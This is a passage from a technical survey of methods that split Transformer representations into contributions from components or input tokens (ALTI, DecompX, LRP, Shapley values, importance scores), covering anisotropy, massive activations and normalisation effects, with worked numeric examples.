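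They compared the resulting scores with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input embedding. On BERT models trained for sentiment, textual inference and hate speech detection, the average rank correlations were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.72, compared with −0.11, −0.06 and 0.12 for raw attention weights. But the results depended heavily on which parts of the layer they included. On the sentiment task, the correlation was 0.73 with the residual connection alone, fell to −0.21 when they added the first normalisation, and rose to 0.77 when they added the second as well. Gradients are an imperfect standard because they describe the effect of small changes, not the effect of a whole word.

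The other method is ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, based on distance instead of length. They reasoned that a vector contributes more the closer it lies to the total. If $y$ is the output and $T_j$ the part from position $j$, the share of $j$ is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1)} ,$$

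where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For example, suppose that (4, 0) and (−1, 4) add up to (3, 4). Their ordinary lengths are nearly equal, 4 and 4.12. Their distances from the total are 5 and 4, and subtracting these from 7 gives 2 and 3, so the shares are 40% and 60%.

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with other methods by removing up to half of the tokens, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recording how far the probability of the original prediction fell. A larger fall means that the method had found tokens the prediction depended on. For BERT on short film reviews, ALTI scored 0.317 and GlobEnc 0.174. The best gradient method, integrated gradients, scored 0.223. It averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. On a dataset of longer reviews, ALTI scored 0.308 and the other two about 0.21.

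Much of ALTI's gain came from using distance. The score on the short reviews was still 0.300 when Euclidean distance was used instead, but it fell to 0.134 when each vector's length replaced its distance. The second normalisation, which mattered a lot in GlobEnc, made almost no difference in ALTI. ALTI also ranked tokens more consistently than gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting point.

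Both methods have a weakness that comes from multiplying shares. Suppose a head in the second layer averages two positions and leaves the vectors otherwise unchanged, and the parts at those positions after the first layer are as follows.

| | Part from token A | Part from token B |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Position 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

A cancels out of the result, but rollout still gives A and B 50% each, because each made up half of both positions by length. Detecting the cancellation requires tracking the vectors themselves through the layers, which means the feed-forward sublayers can no longer be left out.

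### Replacing the activation function with a line

Two groups published a way of doing this in 2023. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, replace the activation function $\varphi$ at each neuron with its tangent. If the neuron receives a total of $z$, then

$$\varphi(z) = s\,z + t, \qquad s = \varphi'(z), \qquad t = \varphi(z) - \varphi'(z)\,z .$$

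The slope $s$ and the intercept $t$ depend on the neuron's total input. Once set, they stay constant, so the neuron multiplies every part of that input by the same $s$.

For each pair of positions, the method keeps a vector $x_{i \leftarrow k}$, which is the part of the representation at position $i$ that comes from token $k$. It keeps one more vector at each position for the biases. For a pre-norm model, the calculation goes as follows.

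1. At the start, $x_{i \leftarrow i}$ is the embedding of token $i$, and all other parts are zero.
2. In each layer, the method subtracts from every part its own mean, and divides it by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
3. It applies the model's attention weights and matrices to the parts from each token separately, and adds the results to the old parts.
4. It normalises again in the same way, giving parts $n_{i \leftarrow k}$, and sends these through the feed-forward sublayer with the slopes in place of the activation function:

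$$x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\text{new}} = x_{i \leftarrow k} + \big( s \odot (n_{i \leftarrow k} W_1) \big) W_2 .$$

The biases and intercepts go into the additional vector. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every layer, and then normalising once more, gives parts that add up exactly to the final representation. Each part also contributes a known amount to every logit. Oh and Schuler therefore call the decomposition exact, but how much each token receives depends on the choice of tangent.

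They scored each token by subtracting its part from the logits and measuring how much the log probability of the next word changed. On a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a 2022 language model, these scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. The words with the highest scores were mostly ones that often occur together with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". Grammatical links explained less of the variation in scores, and references to the same person or thing explained even less. The scores picked out grammatically related words with a precision of 56%, against 29% for random choice. They were worse than a simple rule at picking out the words that personal pronouns refer back to (27% against 37%). None of these experiments tested whether deleting a word from the input changes the probability as calculated.

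The second method, from Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, also carries vectors through all the layers, but uses a different line. It runs from the origin to the point where the neuron actually is, so its slope is $\varphi(z)/z$ and it has no intercept. For ReLU, the two lines are the same. For GELU they can differ a lot. Suppose that a GELU neuron receives +3 from token A and −4 from token B, a total of −1, and outputs −0.16:

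| Line | Slope | Part from A | Part from B | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | −0.08 | −0.25 | +0.33 | −0.24 |
| Through the origin | 0.16 | +0.48 | −0.63 | none |

Both rows add up to −0.16, apart from rounding, but the signs for A and B are reversed. The signs reverse because GELU falls slightly before it rises, so its tangent at −1 slopes downwards. Modarressi and colleagues knew of this region but disregarded it because the values there are small.

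They also divide each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of each token's vector with the bias, so a long vector that lies along the bias gets a large share. Finally, they pass the parts through the classifier on top of BERT to get a positive or negative number for each token and each possible answer.

To test the method, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens with the mask token used in BERT's training and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the average drop over different amounts of masking, and a larger drop is better.

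| Method | Film reviews | Textual inference | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward sublayers | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Keeping only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered accuracy on the film reviews by 2.64 points, from 92.89. With the best competing vector method's ranking, accuracy fell by 7.34 points.

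The line through the origin is not the main reason for this success, though. Adding the feed-forward sublayers to GlobEnc helped only slightly. In DecompX, leaving out the classifier did more damage than leaving out the feed-forward sublayers. Without the classifier, the scores measure how much of a token is in the final vector, but not whether the token counts for or against the predicted class. Carrying vectors instead of shares also helped, even in a version without feed-forward sublayers or biases. A masking test uses only the ranking of the tokens, so it gives little evidence about whether +0.48 is a better number than −0.25.

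Yang and colleagues used a third method in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (2023). According to Mickus and Vázquez, they limited it to activation functions with suitable mathematical properties. ReLU is convenient because it consists of two straight pieces, so a line matches it exactly as long as no neuron's input crosses zero. Mickus and Vázquez used Oh and Schuler's tangents to compare translation models. They caution that the slopes depend on the whole vector at a position, and therefore on all the tokens in it, which makes the attribution to any single token less clear.

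### Token-wise methods since 2025

More recent work has extended these ideas to models that generate text. *DePass* (2025) again splits each representation into one part per input token, and each logit then splits in the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which approximates the logit by a linear function with the same gradients and combines these gradients with weights taken from attention. It deliberately gives some credit to tokens that resemble the attended ones, even if they received little attention themselves.

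Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared three methods that divide up a logit. All of them treat the standard deviation in the normalisation as a constant, but they differ elsewhere:

- ALTI-Logit, a successor of ALTI, follows the attention outputs back to the tokens but leaves each feed-forward output as a separate term.
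- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and works backwards. At each neuron, it divides the credit in proportion to what each input contributed to the total.
- AttnLRP works in the same way, but does not treat the attention weights as constants.

This last difference matters because the attention weights also depend on the tokens. Suppose a weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4 to give 3. LRP credits all 3 to the value. AttnLRP credits 1.5 to the value and 1.5 to the weight, then traces the weight's share back to the queries and keys. A token that only affects how much attention other tokens get can therefore receive credit under AttnLRP but not under LRP.

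The test used 29,000 sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so the subject of the verb should matter most. For GPT-2 small (2019), one of the two top-ranked tokens belonged to the subject in 87% of cases with ALTI-Logit, 74% with LRP and 71% with AttnLRP. For a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters (2024), AttnLRP scored highest, at 88%, and the other two reached 69%. Larger versions of both models showed the same reversal between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, given that the architectures share most of their parts. A method that did well on BERT or GPT-2 may therefore do poorly on a newer model.

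At a single neuron, several of these methods turn out to be the same. If the neuron has no bias and receives parts $c_k$ with the total $z$, LRP gives each part $c_k\,\varphi(z)/z$, which is the DecompX rule. Integrated gradients that start from zero give

$$c_k \int_0^1 \varphi'(uz)\,du = c_k\,\frac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(0)}{z} ,$$

and this is again the same, because $\varphi(0) = 0$ for both ReLU and GELU. Over several steps the methods can diverge. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the attention and feed-forward parts of a BERT layer separately, multiplies the results, and compares them with the gradients for the layer as a whole. For ordinary gradients at one point, the chain rule guarantees that the two agree. It gives no such guarantee for gradients averaged along a path.

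*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea of one matrix per input to the whole model. It computes derivatives while holding parts of the network's nonlinear operations constant. This gives a linear map from the input embeddings that reproduces the model's output, and the outputs of individual layers, almost exactly. The map is valid only for that input, and the map for a nearby input can be extremely different. Reproducing the output for one input therefore does not show what the model would do if a word were missing.

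### One neuron, several answers

The difference appears even in a single ReLU neuron. Suppose it receives +3 from token A and −2 from token B, and so outputs 1. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive totals, so both line methods credit A with +3 and B with −2.

Alternatively, we can remove one token at a time. Without A the output would be 0, so A accounts for +1. Without B it would be 3, so B accounts for −2. These are real changes in the output, but they add up to −1, while the original output is 1. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) applies the same idea to attention. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the resulting representations differ in direction from the originals.

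Shapley values, which come from game theory, make the tokens' contributions add up to the total change in the output. A token's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the tokens are added in every possible order. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and B then lowers it to 1. If B comes first, the output stays at 0, and A then raises it to 1. On average, A gets +2 and B gets −1.

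If B contributes −4 instead of −2, the total is −1 and the output is 0. The slope of ReLU is 0 at −1, so neither token gets any credit, even though removing B would raise the output from 0 to 3.

Mickus and colleagues mention another exact split, ReLU(v) = v + ReLU(−v). It leaves every part of v unchanged and treats the second term as an offset that belongs to no token.

| Rule | +3 and −2, output 1 | +3 and −4, output 0 | Adds up to the output? |
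|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | +3, −2 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Removing one token | +1, −2 | 0, −3 | No |
| Shapley average | +2, −1 | +1.5, −1.5 | Yes |
| Pass-through with offset | +3, −2, offset 0 | +3, −4, offset +1 | Yes |

Three of the four rules give parts that sum to the correct total in both cases, but they divide it differently between A and B, so the choice between them depends on what one wants to know, not on whether the parts sum correctly. In the second case, slightly changing either token would leave the output at 0, as the slope indicates. But the slope is misleading about the effect of deleting a token, because B's whole effect is to keep the neuron off.

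Shapley values account for this effect, but calculating them exactly for a sentence of 20 tokens takes about a million runs of the model, one for each subset of the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues left SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, out of their comparison because earlier work had found such methods inefficient and unreliable. The slope methods need only one or two passes through the model, but in a ReLU network they attribute nothing to a token for switching neurons off.

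## What do the norm and direction of a contribution measure?

Whether they split a representation by component or by input token, researchers commonly use three numbers to compare the terms. For a contribution $z$ to a representation $e$,

- the norm ratio $\lVert z \rVert / \lVert e \rVert$ is the length of the contribution relative to the whole;
- the cosine similarity $\cos(z, e) = z \cdot e \,/\, (\lVert z \rVert \lVert e \rVert)$ compares their directions;
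- the importance score $\mu(z, e) = z \cdot e \,/\, \lVert e \rVert^2$ combines length and direction.

Mickus and Vázquez used the norm ratio and the cosine because both are simple and easy to interpret. The importance score comes from Mickus and colleagues' 2022 study of BERT.

### How the three measures are related

Multiplying the norm ratio by the cosine cancels the length of $z$ and gives the importance score:

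$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} \cdot \frac{z \cdot e}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert} = \frac{z \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2} .$$

The importance scores of all the terms sum to 1, because the dot product distributes over addition:

$$\sum_i \frac{z_i \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right) \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = \frac{e \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = 1 .$$

Geometrically, the score is the length of the projection of $z$ onto the line through $e$, divided by the length of $e$. It is negative if $z$ points more than 90° away from $e$.

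For example, let three components write A = (10, 0), B = (−9, 0) and C = (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41.

| Contribution | Norm ratio | Cosine | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 7.07 | 0.71 | 5 |
| B = (−9, 0) | 6.36 | −0.71 | −4.5 |
| C = (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

A and B nearly cancel. Their sum is (1, 0), which is as long as C. We can add importance scores when we merge terms, so A and B counted as a single term would have a score of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The merged term's norm ratio is 0.71, which is not the sum of the norm ratios of A and B.

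The norm ratios of all terms add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if every term points the same way. Here they add up to 14.1. But the total can be high even without cancellation. For example, a hundred equally long terms at right angles to one another each have a norm ratio of 0.1, and these add up to 10.

The cosine needs a similar baseline. A contribution is part of the total, so it tends to point somewhat in the total's direction even when it is unrelated to the other terms. If a term is at right angles to the sum of all the others, as C is, its cosine equals its norm ratio. The 157 terms of BERT-base would each have a cosine of 0.08 if they were equally long and at right angles to each other, so a cosine of that size is no evidence that a component works together with the rest.

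In preliminary experiments, Mickus and Vázquez also tried the distance between a contribution and the total. This adds no new information, because the other measures already determine it:

$$\frac{\lVert e - z \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = 1 - 2\mu + \left(\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert}\right)^2 .$$

### What later components read

The measures show how large a contribution is and how closely it aligns with the total, but not whether any later part of the model uses it. A later component takes dot products of the representation with its own weights, so the result depends on the directions of those weights.

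| Weights of the later component | From A | From B | From C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | −9 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | −9 | 1 | 2 |

A component with the weights (0, 1) gets its whole result from C, the term with the smallest norm ratio and the importance score closest to zero. The shares of the result (5, −4.5 and 0.5) match the importance scores only in the last row, because the weights there point in the direction of the total. In general, a contribution's share of the result for weights $w$ is $w \cdot z / w \cdot e$, and setting $w = e$ gives the importance score. The score is therefore correct for one set of weights, which later components need not have.

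However, if the model divides the total by its length before the later component reads it, A affects the result even though the component ignores the coordinate that A writes to. With A, the component with the weights (0, 1) gets 1/1.41 = 0.71. Without A, the total would be (−9, 1), with a length of 9.06, and the component would get 0.11. A large norm ratio does indicate this influence through normalisation, which affects everything that reads the representation.

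*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the weights of trained models to measure how much the directions that an earlier head writes to overlap with those that a later head reads. Each head of GPT-2 small has 64-number queries, keys and values, so it can read at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions for each of them. It can also write to at most 64. The score pairs directions from the two sets, starting with the best match, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between them. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (the same directions). Two random sets would score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average.

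They compared this with Elhage and colleagues' older composition score, which is the size of the product of two heads' weight matrices divided by the sizes of the matrices. Over all pairs of heads, the two measures ranked pairs similarly (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89), but among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. The composition score gives extra weight to directions in which the matrices are large. The strongest pairs by overlap included more of the heads already known to cooperate on a name-completion task than the strongest pairs by composition score did. However, overlap describes only what a later head can read, not how much an earlier head wrote there for a given input. Describing how a multidimensional feature is used would also require more than one vector of weights.

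### The same behaviour with different norms

Norms also depend on parameter choices that do not affect a model's output. For example, the value bias $b^V$ of an attention head contributes a constant to the head's output, whatever the attention weights are. Adding any vector $u$ to this bias therefore changes the output by $uW^O$ on every input, and subtracting $uW^O$ from the output bias of the attention sublayer cancels the change exactly. The attention weights stay the same because queries and keys do not depend on the value bias. *BEFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning a model's biases, uses the same fact to treat a value bias as equivalent to an output bias.

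Suppose that C comes from such a head and that the output bias is zero. If we choose $u$ so that $uW^O$ = (100, 0), the head contributes (100, 1) and the output bias contributes (−100, 0). The total is still (1, 1), and the model behaves as before on every input. But the head's norm ratio rises from 0.71 to 70.7 and its importance score from 0.5 to 50.5, while the bias gets a score of −50. With a larger $u$, the head's ratio and score can grow without limit.

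Training is unlikely to produce such extreme values, but the model's behaviour does not determine how the constant is divided between the two biases. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) describes a continuous family of weights and biases that all compute the same function. A norm that varies within such a family cannot, by itself, explain anything the model does.

Mickus and colleagues' grouping of terms for BERT avoids this problem because it puts all value and output biases into the term $c$. The problem also does not arise in models without these biases. Pre-norm models with full layer normalisation have a similar problem. They subtract the mean of the representation's entries before every component, so adding the same number to all entries of a sublayer's output can make its norm arbitrarily large without affecting the rest of the model.

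Measuring contributions in the residual stream has an advantage over measuring weights or intermediate vectors. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can multiply a head's value matrix and value bias by any positive number and divide its output matrix by the same number. This changes the lengths of the values and the sizes of the two matrices' gradients, but the head's contribution stays the same, and so do all three measures.

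### Changes that the measures do not register

Some larger changes also leave the measures unchanged. Rotating all contributions together preserves every length and dot product. If we rotate the example by 90 degrees, A becomes (0, 10), B becomes (0, −9), C becomes (−1, 0) and the total becomes (−1, 1). The importance scores are still 5, −4.5 and 0.5. Multiplying all contributions by the same number doesn't change the measures either, because each one divides by the length of the total.

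Such a rotation need not change a Transformer's behaviour. In a model with RMSNorm, one first merges the gains into the neighbouring matrices, then rotates every matrix that writes to the residual stream and applies the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that this works because RMSNorm without gains only divides a vector by its size, so rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. Multiplying all contributions by the same factor also leaves the behaviour of such a model unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

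*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that Transformers with the same architecture but different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence comes from small models, the largest being Pythia-70m. It also reports that the weights themselves do not match after a rotation, because each component can produce the same outputs with many different weights. A rotation or a common rescaling would preserve the norm ratios, cosines and importance scores of the components, so neither can explain differences in these numbers between runs, such as those Mickus and Vázquez found. One possible reason for such differences is that the runs divide the computation, or the biases, differently among their components.

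Stretching the coordinates by different amounts, however, changes all three measures. This can happen at the last normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If both gains in the example start at 1, we can change the first to 0.1 and multiply the first entry of every output vector by 10 without changing any logits, provided that the model does not also use the output vectors as its input embeddings. But the contributions after the gain become (1, 0), (−0.9, 0) and (0, 1), and their total becomes (0.1, 1). The importance scores change from 5, −4.5 and 0.5 to 0.10, −0.09 and 0.99. C goes from the least to the most important term, although the model makes the same predictions from the same computations.

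Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, studied this effect for any invertible matrix applied to a representation and reversed in the following layer. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, such a matrix changed the cosines between representations by 0.13 on average. About 28% of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed, while the predictions stayed identical. A small convolutional network for photographs showed smaller changes in cosine (0.05) but a similar change in neighbours. The residual stream of a Transformer allows fewer such matrices, because the normalisations depend on the vector's length, which most matrices would change. After the last normalisation, any invertible matrix is possible in principle. Cain recommends using quantities that these changes do not affect, or stating the chosen coordinates.

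### Shared directions and dominant coordinates

The problems in these examples are severe in trained models because the representations have some unusual properties. One is anisotropy, which means that the representations of different tokens point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly. The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a study of association tests for word vectors, found averages of 0.997 for GPT-2 and 0.821 for BERT, compared with 0.059 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

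Suppose that a model represents two tokens as (100, 1) and (100, −1), which have a cosine of 0.9998. One component writes (100, 0) for both tokens, and another writes (0, 1) for the first token and (0, −1) for the second. The first component has an importance score of 0.9999, but only the second component distinguishes the tokens. A component can therefore score high because it supplies what all representations have in common. The cosine between a layer's input and output, which some researchers use to choose layers to remove, has the same weakness.

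Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one adds to the average cosine over half a million pairs of Wikipedia tokens, in four models with 768 coordinates. In the second-to-last layer, a single coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine in BERT and over 99% in XLNet, a 2019 language model. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. By these figures, the dominant coordinate makes up about 99% of the vector's squared length. What a component writes to that coordinate then almost entirely determines its importance score.

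A coordinate with a large but constant value would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new cosines explained. The figure was less than 5% after they removed one coordinate from the same layer of BERT, and over 99% for word2vec.

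Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how far the models' predicted probabilities shifted. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than elsewhere. Those that dominated the cosine mostly varied with a token's position in the text and whether it was punctuation.

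### Very long vectors at the first token

In current models, the most extreme values appear at only a few tokens, usually the first token of the text and some punctuation. Researchers call these values massive activations. The same tokens often act as attention sinks, which means many heads give them a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 sublayers, the fourth sublayer adds huge values to a few coordinates of certain tokens' representations. These values remain until the 62nd sublayer adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This is an example, in a trained model, of the cancellation between A and B. Both sublayers have enormous norm ratios relative to the token's final representation, even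 though their effects on these coordinates largely cancel. All the other sublayers appear negligible relative to a representation in between, because their contributions to these coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

Sun and colleagues also explain how massive activations arise. In the feed-forward sublayers that create them, the two numbers whose product is a neuron's activation are both nearly linear functions of the input. The output in the affected coordinates therefore grows roughly with the square of the normalised input's component along one particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are always 1 and the attention sublayers apply the same linear map to it in every text. In the models they studied, this map pushes the first token towards that direction. Over 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations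 in the first position, but few did so later in a text.

Other researchers give somewhat different accounts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, and links this to that layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) proposes another mechanism and argues that a condition required by an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. The details may therefore vary between model families.

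The size of these activations has little to do with how well a model works. Sun and colleagues tested this by training versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one setting at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Share of attention sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
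| None (pre-norm) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each sublayer's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Gates that can switch off attention outputs | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The largest activation varies almost 200-fold, while perplexity stays between 9.8 and 10.4. The extra normalisation makes the activations much smaller but hardly affects the attention sinks, so the sinks do not require such large values.

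In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with existing models. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation of GPT-2 with a fixed number, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the model briefly after each step. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector rises from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in the third layer. Without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls only from 55.3% to 45.3%. On text similar to its fine-tuning data, the model without normalisation predicted almost as well as a version fine-tuned with normalisation (a loss of 2.764 compared with 2.739).

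A contribution of length 50 to the first token thus has a norm ratio of 0.014 in the original model and at least 0.1 in the modified one. Yet most heads that attended heavily to this token still do. The fine-tuning included a penalty for differences in scale between tokens, which favours shorter first-token vectors, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the penalty. They think the model learns to keep the lengths similar once normalisation no longer evens them out.

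Very long first-token vectors can also distort averages over a text. *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) attributes GPT-2's strong anisotropy to a compact cluster of tokens at the beginnings of sentences. Reporting such tokens separately is therefore a simple precaution.

### Centring, standardising and whitening

The mildest correction for these distortions is centring, which subtracts each component's average output over many inputs from its output. The centred contributions add up to the centred representation, and their importance scores still sum to 1. Centring removes the effect of shifting a value bias, because the shift is the same for every input. With the tokens (100, 1) and (100, −1), it also reduces the contribution of the component that always writes (100, 0) to zero, so the other component gets a score of 1.

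Centring discards the part of a component's contribution that is the same on every input, and that part may be useful to the model. Sun and colleagues found that after normalisation, the vectors of tokens with massive activations are nearly constant and help attention heads recognise these tokens as sinks. Centring also doesn't remove a cancellation that varies with the input. Suppose A and B contribute (9, 0) and (−8, 0) on half of the inputs, and (11, 0) and (−10, 0) on the other half. Their centred contributions are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) on the first half, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on the second, so they still cancel.

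One also has to decide which average to subtract. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) splits each representation into an overall average, a part for its position, a part for its text, and a remainder. In GPT-2, the position part was 0.84 of the size of the centred representations on web text, but in Llama 2 it was only 0.14. Subtracting a single average therefore leaves a strong effect of position in GPT-2. Subtracting a separate average for each position would remove this effect, along with the constant part of the first token's vector, but would also hide any component whose function is to mark position.

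Standardising centres each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation, which prevents a few coordinates from dominating. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. But unlike the raw measures, the standardised ones depend on the coordinate axes, so rotating the residual stream can change them.

Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so that the representations vary equally in every direction. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the representations, it multiplies each centred vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Applying this to each contribution keeps the sum intact, and the importance score becomes

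$$\mu_{\text{white}} = \frac{z^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} e}{e^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} e} .$$

This score stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. It therefore also solves the problem with the gains.

The drawback of whitening is that it treats directions in which representations hardly vary the same as directions in which they vary a lot. Suppose A, B and C are already centred and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Whitening then divides the first coordinate by 10, and the scores are again 0.10, −0.09 and 0.99. These scores suit a later component with weights (0, 1), but not one with weights (1, 0), which uses only A and B. Whitening also amplifies noise in directions with little variation, and for 768 coordinates it requires estimating almost 300,000 variances and covariances.

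A low average cosine after such a correction doesn't show that the correction recovered what matters. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* used whitening to lower BERT's average cosine from 0.821 to 0.002, but centring alone makes vectors point in opposing directions about as often as in similar ones. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a map of transportation research, used a related correction to lower the median cosine between papers from 0.833 to −0.010. Its purpose was to find similar papers, so a direction common to all of them was not useful. In a model's internal representations, however, the common part may have a function.

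Recent work gives some reasons to think that it does. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that perfectly even representations can conflict with sorting inputs into clusters, and that anisotropy may be inherent in attention. In its experiments, a few directions taken from the activations accounted for an unusually large part of the gradients during training. Whitening would shrink directions along which activations vary strongly, and these may include the directions in which the model learns most. On the other hand, *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) found that models whose representations spread more widely tend to predict text better. This correlation across models does not show which directions a particular model could do without.

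## What have decompositions shown about the roles of attention and feed-forward sublayers?

A decomposition also lets researchers test what a classifier can predict from a single term, which is more direct than measuring lengths and angles. Mickus and colleagues used both methods on BERT's terms in 2022. The feed-forward sublayers had much higher importance scores than attention, but in the prediction tests the ranking depended on the task.

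### Shares of BERT's representation

To compute the importance scores, they ran BERT-base on the 10,000 European Parliament sentences from their linear-map test. Each score is the share of the total, measured along the total's own direction, that comes from the input, attention, feed-forward or bias term.

The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 at the last layer. The feed-forward term scores 0.4 or more in most layers. The attention term never averages above 0.3, barely more than the bias term. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and makes up as much as 23% of the final representation. Mickus and colleagues think the bias term causes part of BERT's anisotropy, because it pushes all representations towards the same region.

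They also asked whether attention alone can explain what Transformers do if it accounts for only 30% of the representation. However, attention's lower score may be partly due to the extra normalisation that each attention output goes through.

Two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one for finding names and one for answering questions, had much smaller input and bias terms. The study correlated each term's scores before and after fine-tuning and found that the attention scores changed most. The changes were mainly from layer 8 upwards in the name-finding model, but began in the first layer of the question-answering model.

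### Predicting words and word senses from single terms

The first prediction test was BERT's original training task. Mickus and colleagues selected 15% of the word pieces, replaced 80% of these with the mask token and 10% with random word pieces, and left the other 10% unchanged. They then tried to predict the original word piece from one or more of the four terms, using both BERT's own output weights and new weights trained on the same terms.

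The second test used a small neural network to classify the senses of ambiguous words in SemCor, a corpus with sense labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs wherever the study trained new weights or classifiers.

| Terms used | Masked words, BERT's own weights | Masked words, new weights | Word senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.08 | 15.06 | 58.09 |
| Attention | 39.64 | 49.28 | 66.68 |
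| Feed-forward | 1.36 | 53.77 | 64.62 |
| Biases | 4.44 | 9.72 | 57.32 |
| Feed-forward + biases | 48.78 | 53.69 | 64.51 |
| Attention + feed-forward | 22.20 | 55.51 | 65.96 |
| All except feed-forward | 35.23 | 49.33 | 66.69 |
| Full representation | 57.33 | 55.69 | 65.95 |

The feed-forward term is the worst of the four single terms with BERT's own weights but the best with new weights. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "cat" and (0, −1) for "dog". The feed-forward term is (5, 1) where "cat" is correct and (5, −1) where "dog" is correct, and the bias term is always (−5, 0).

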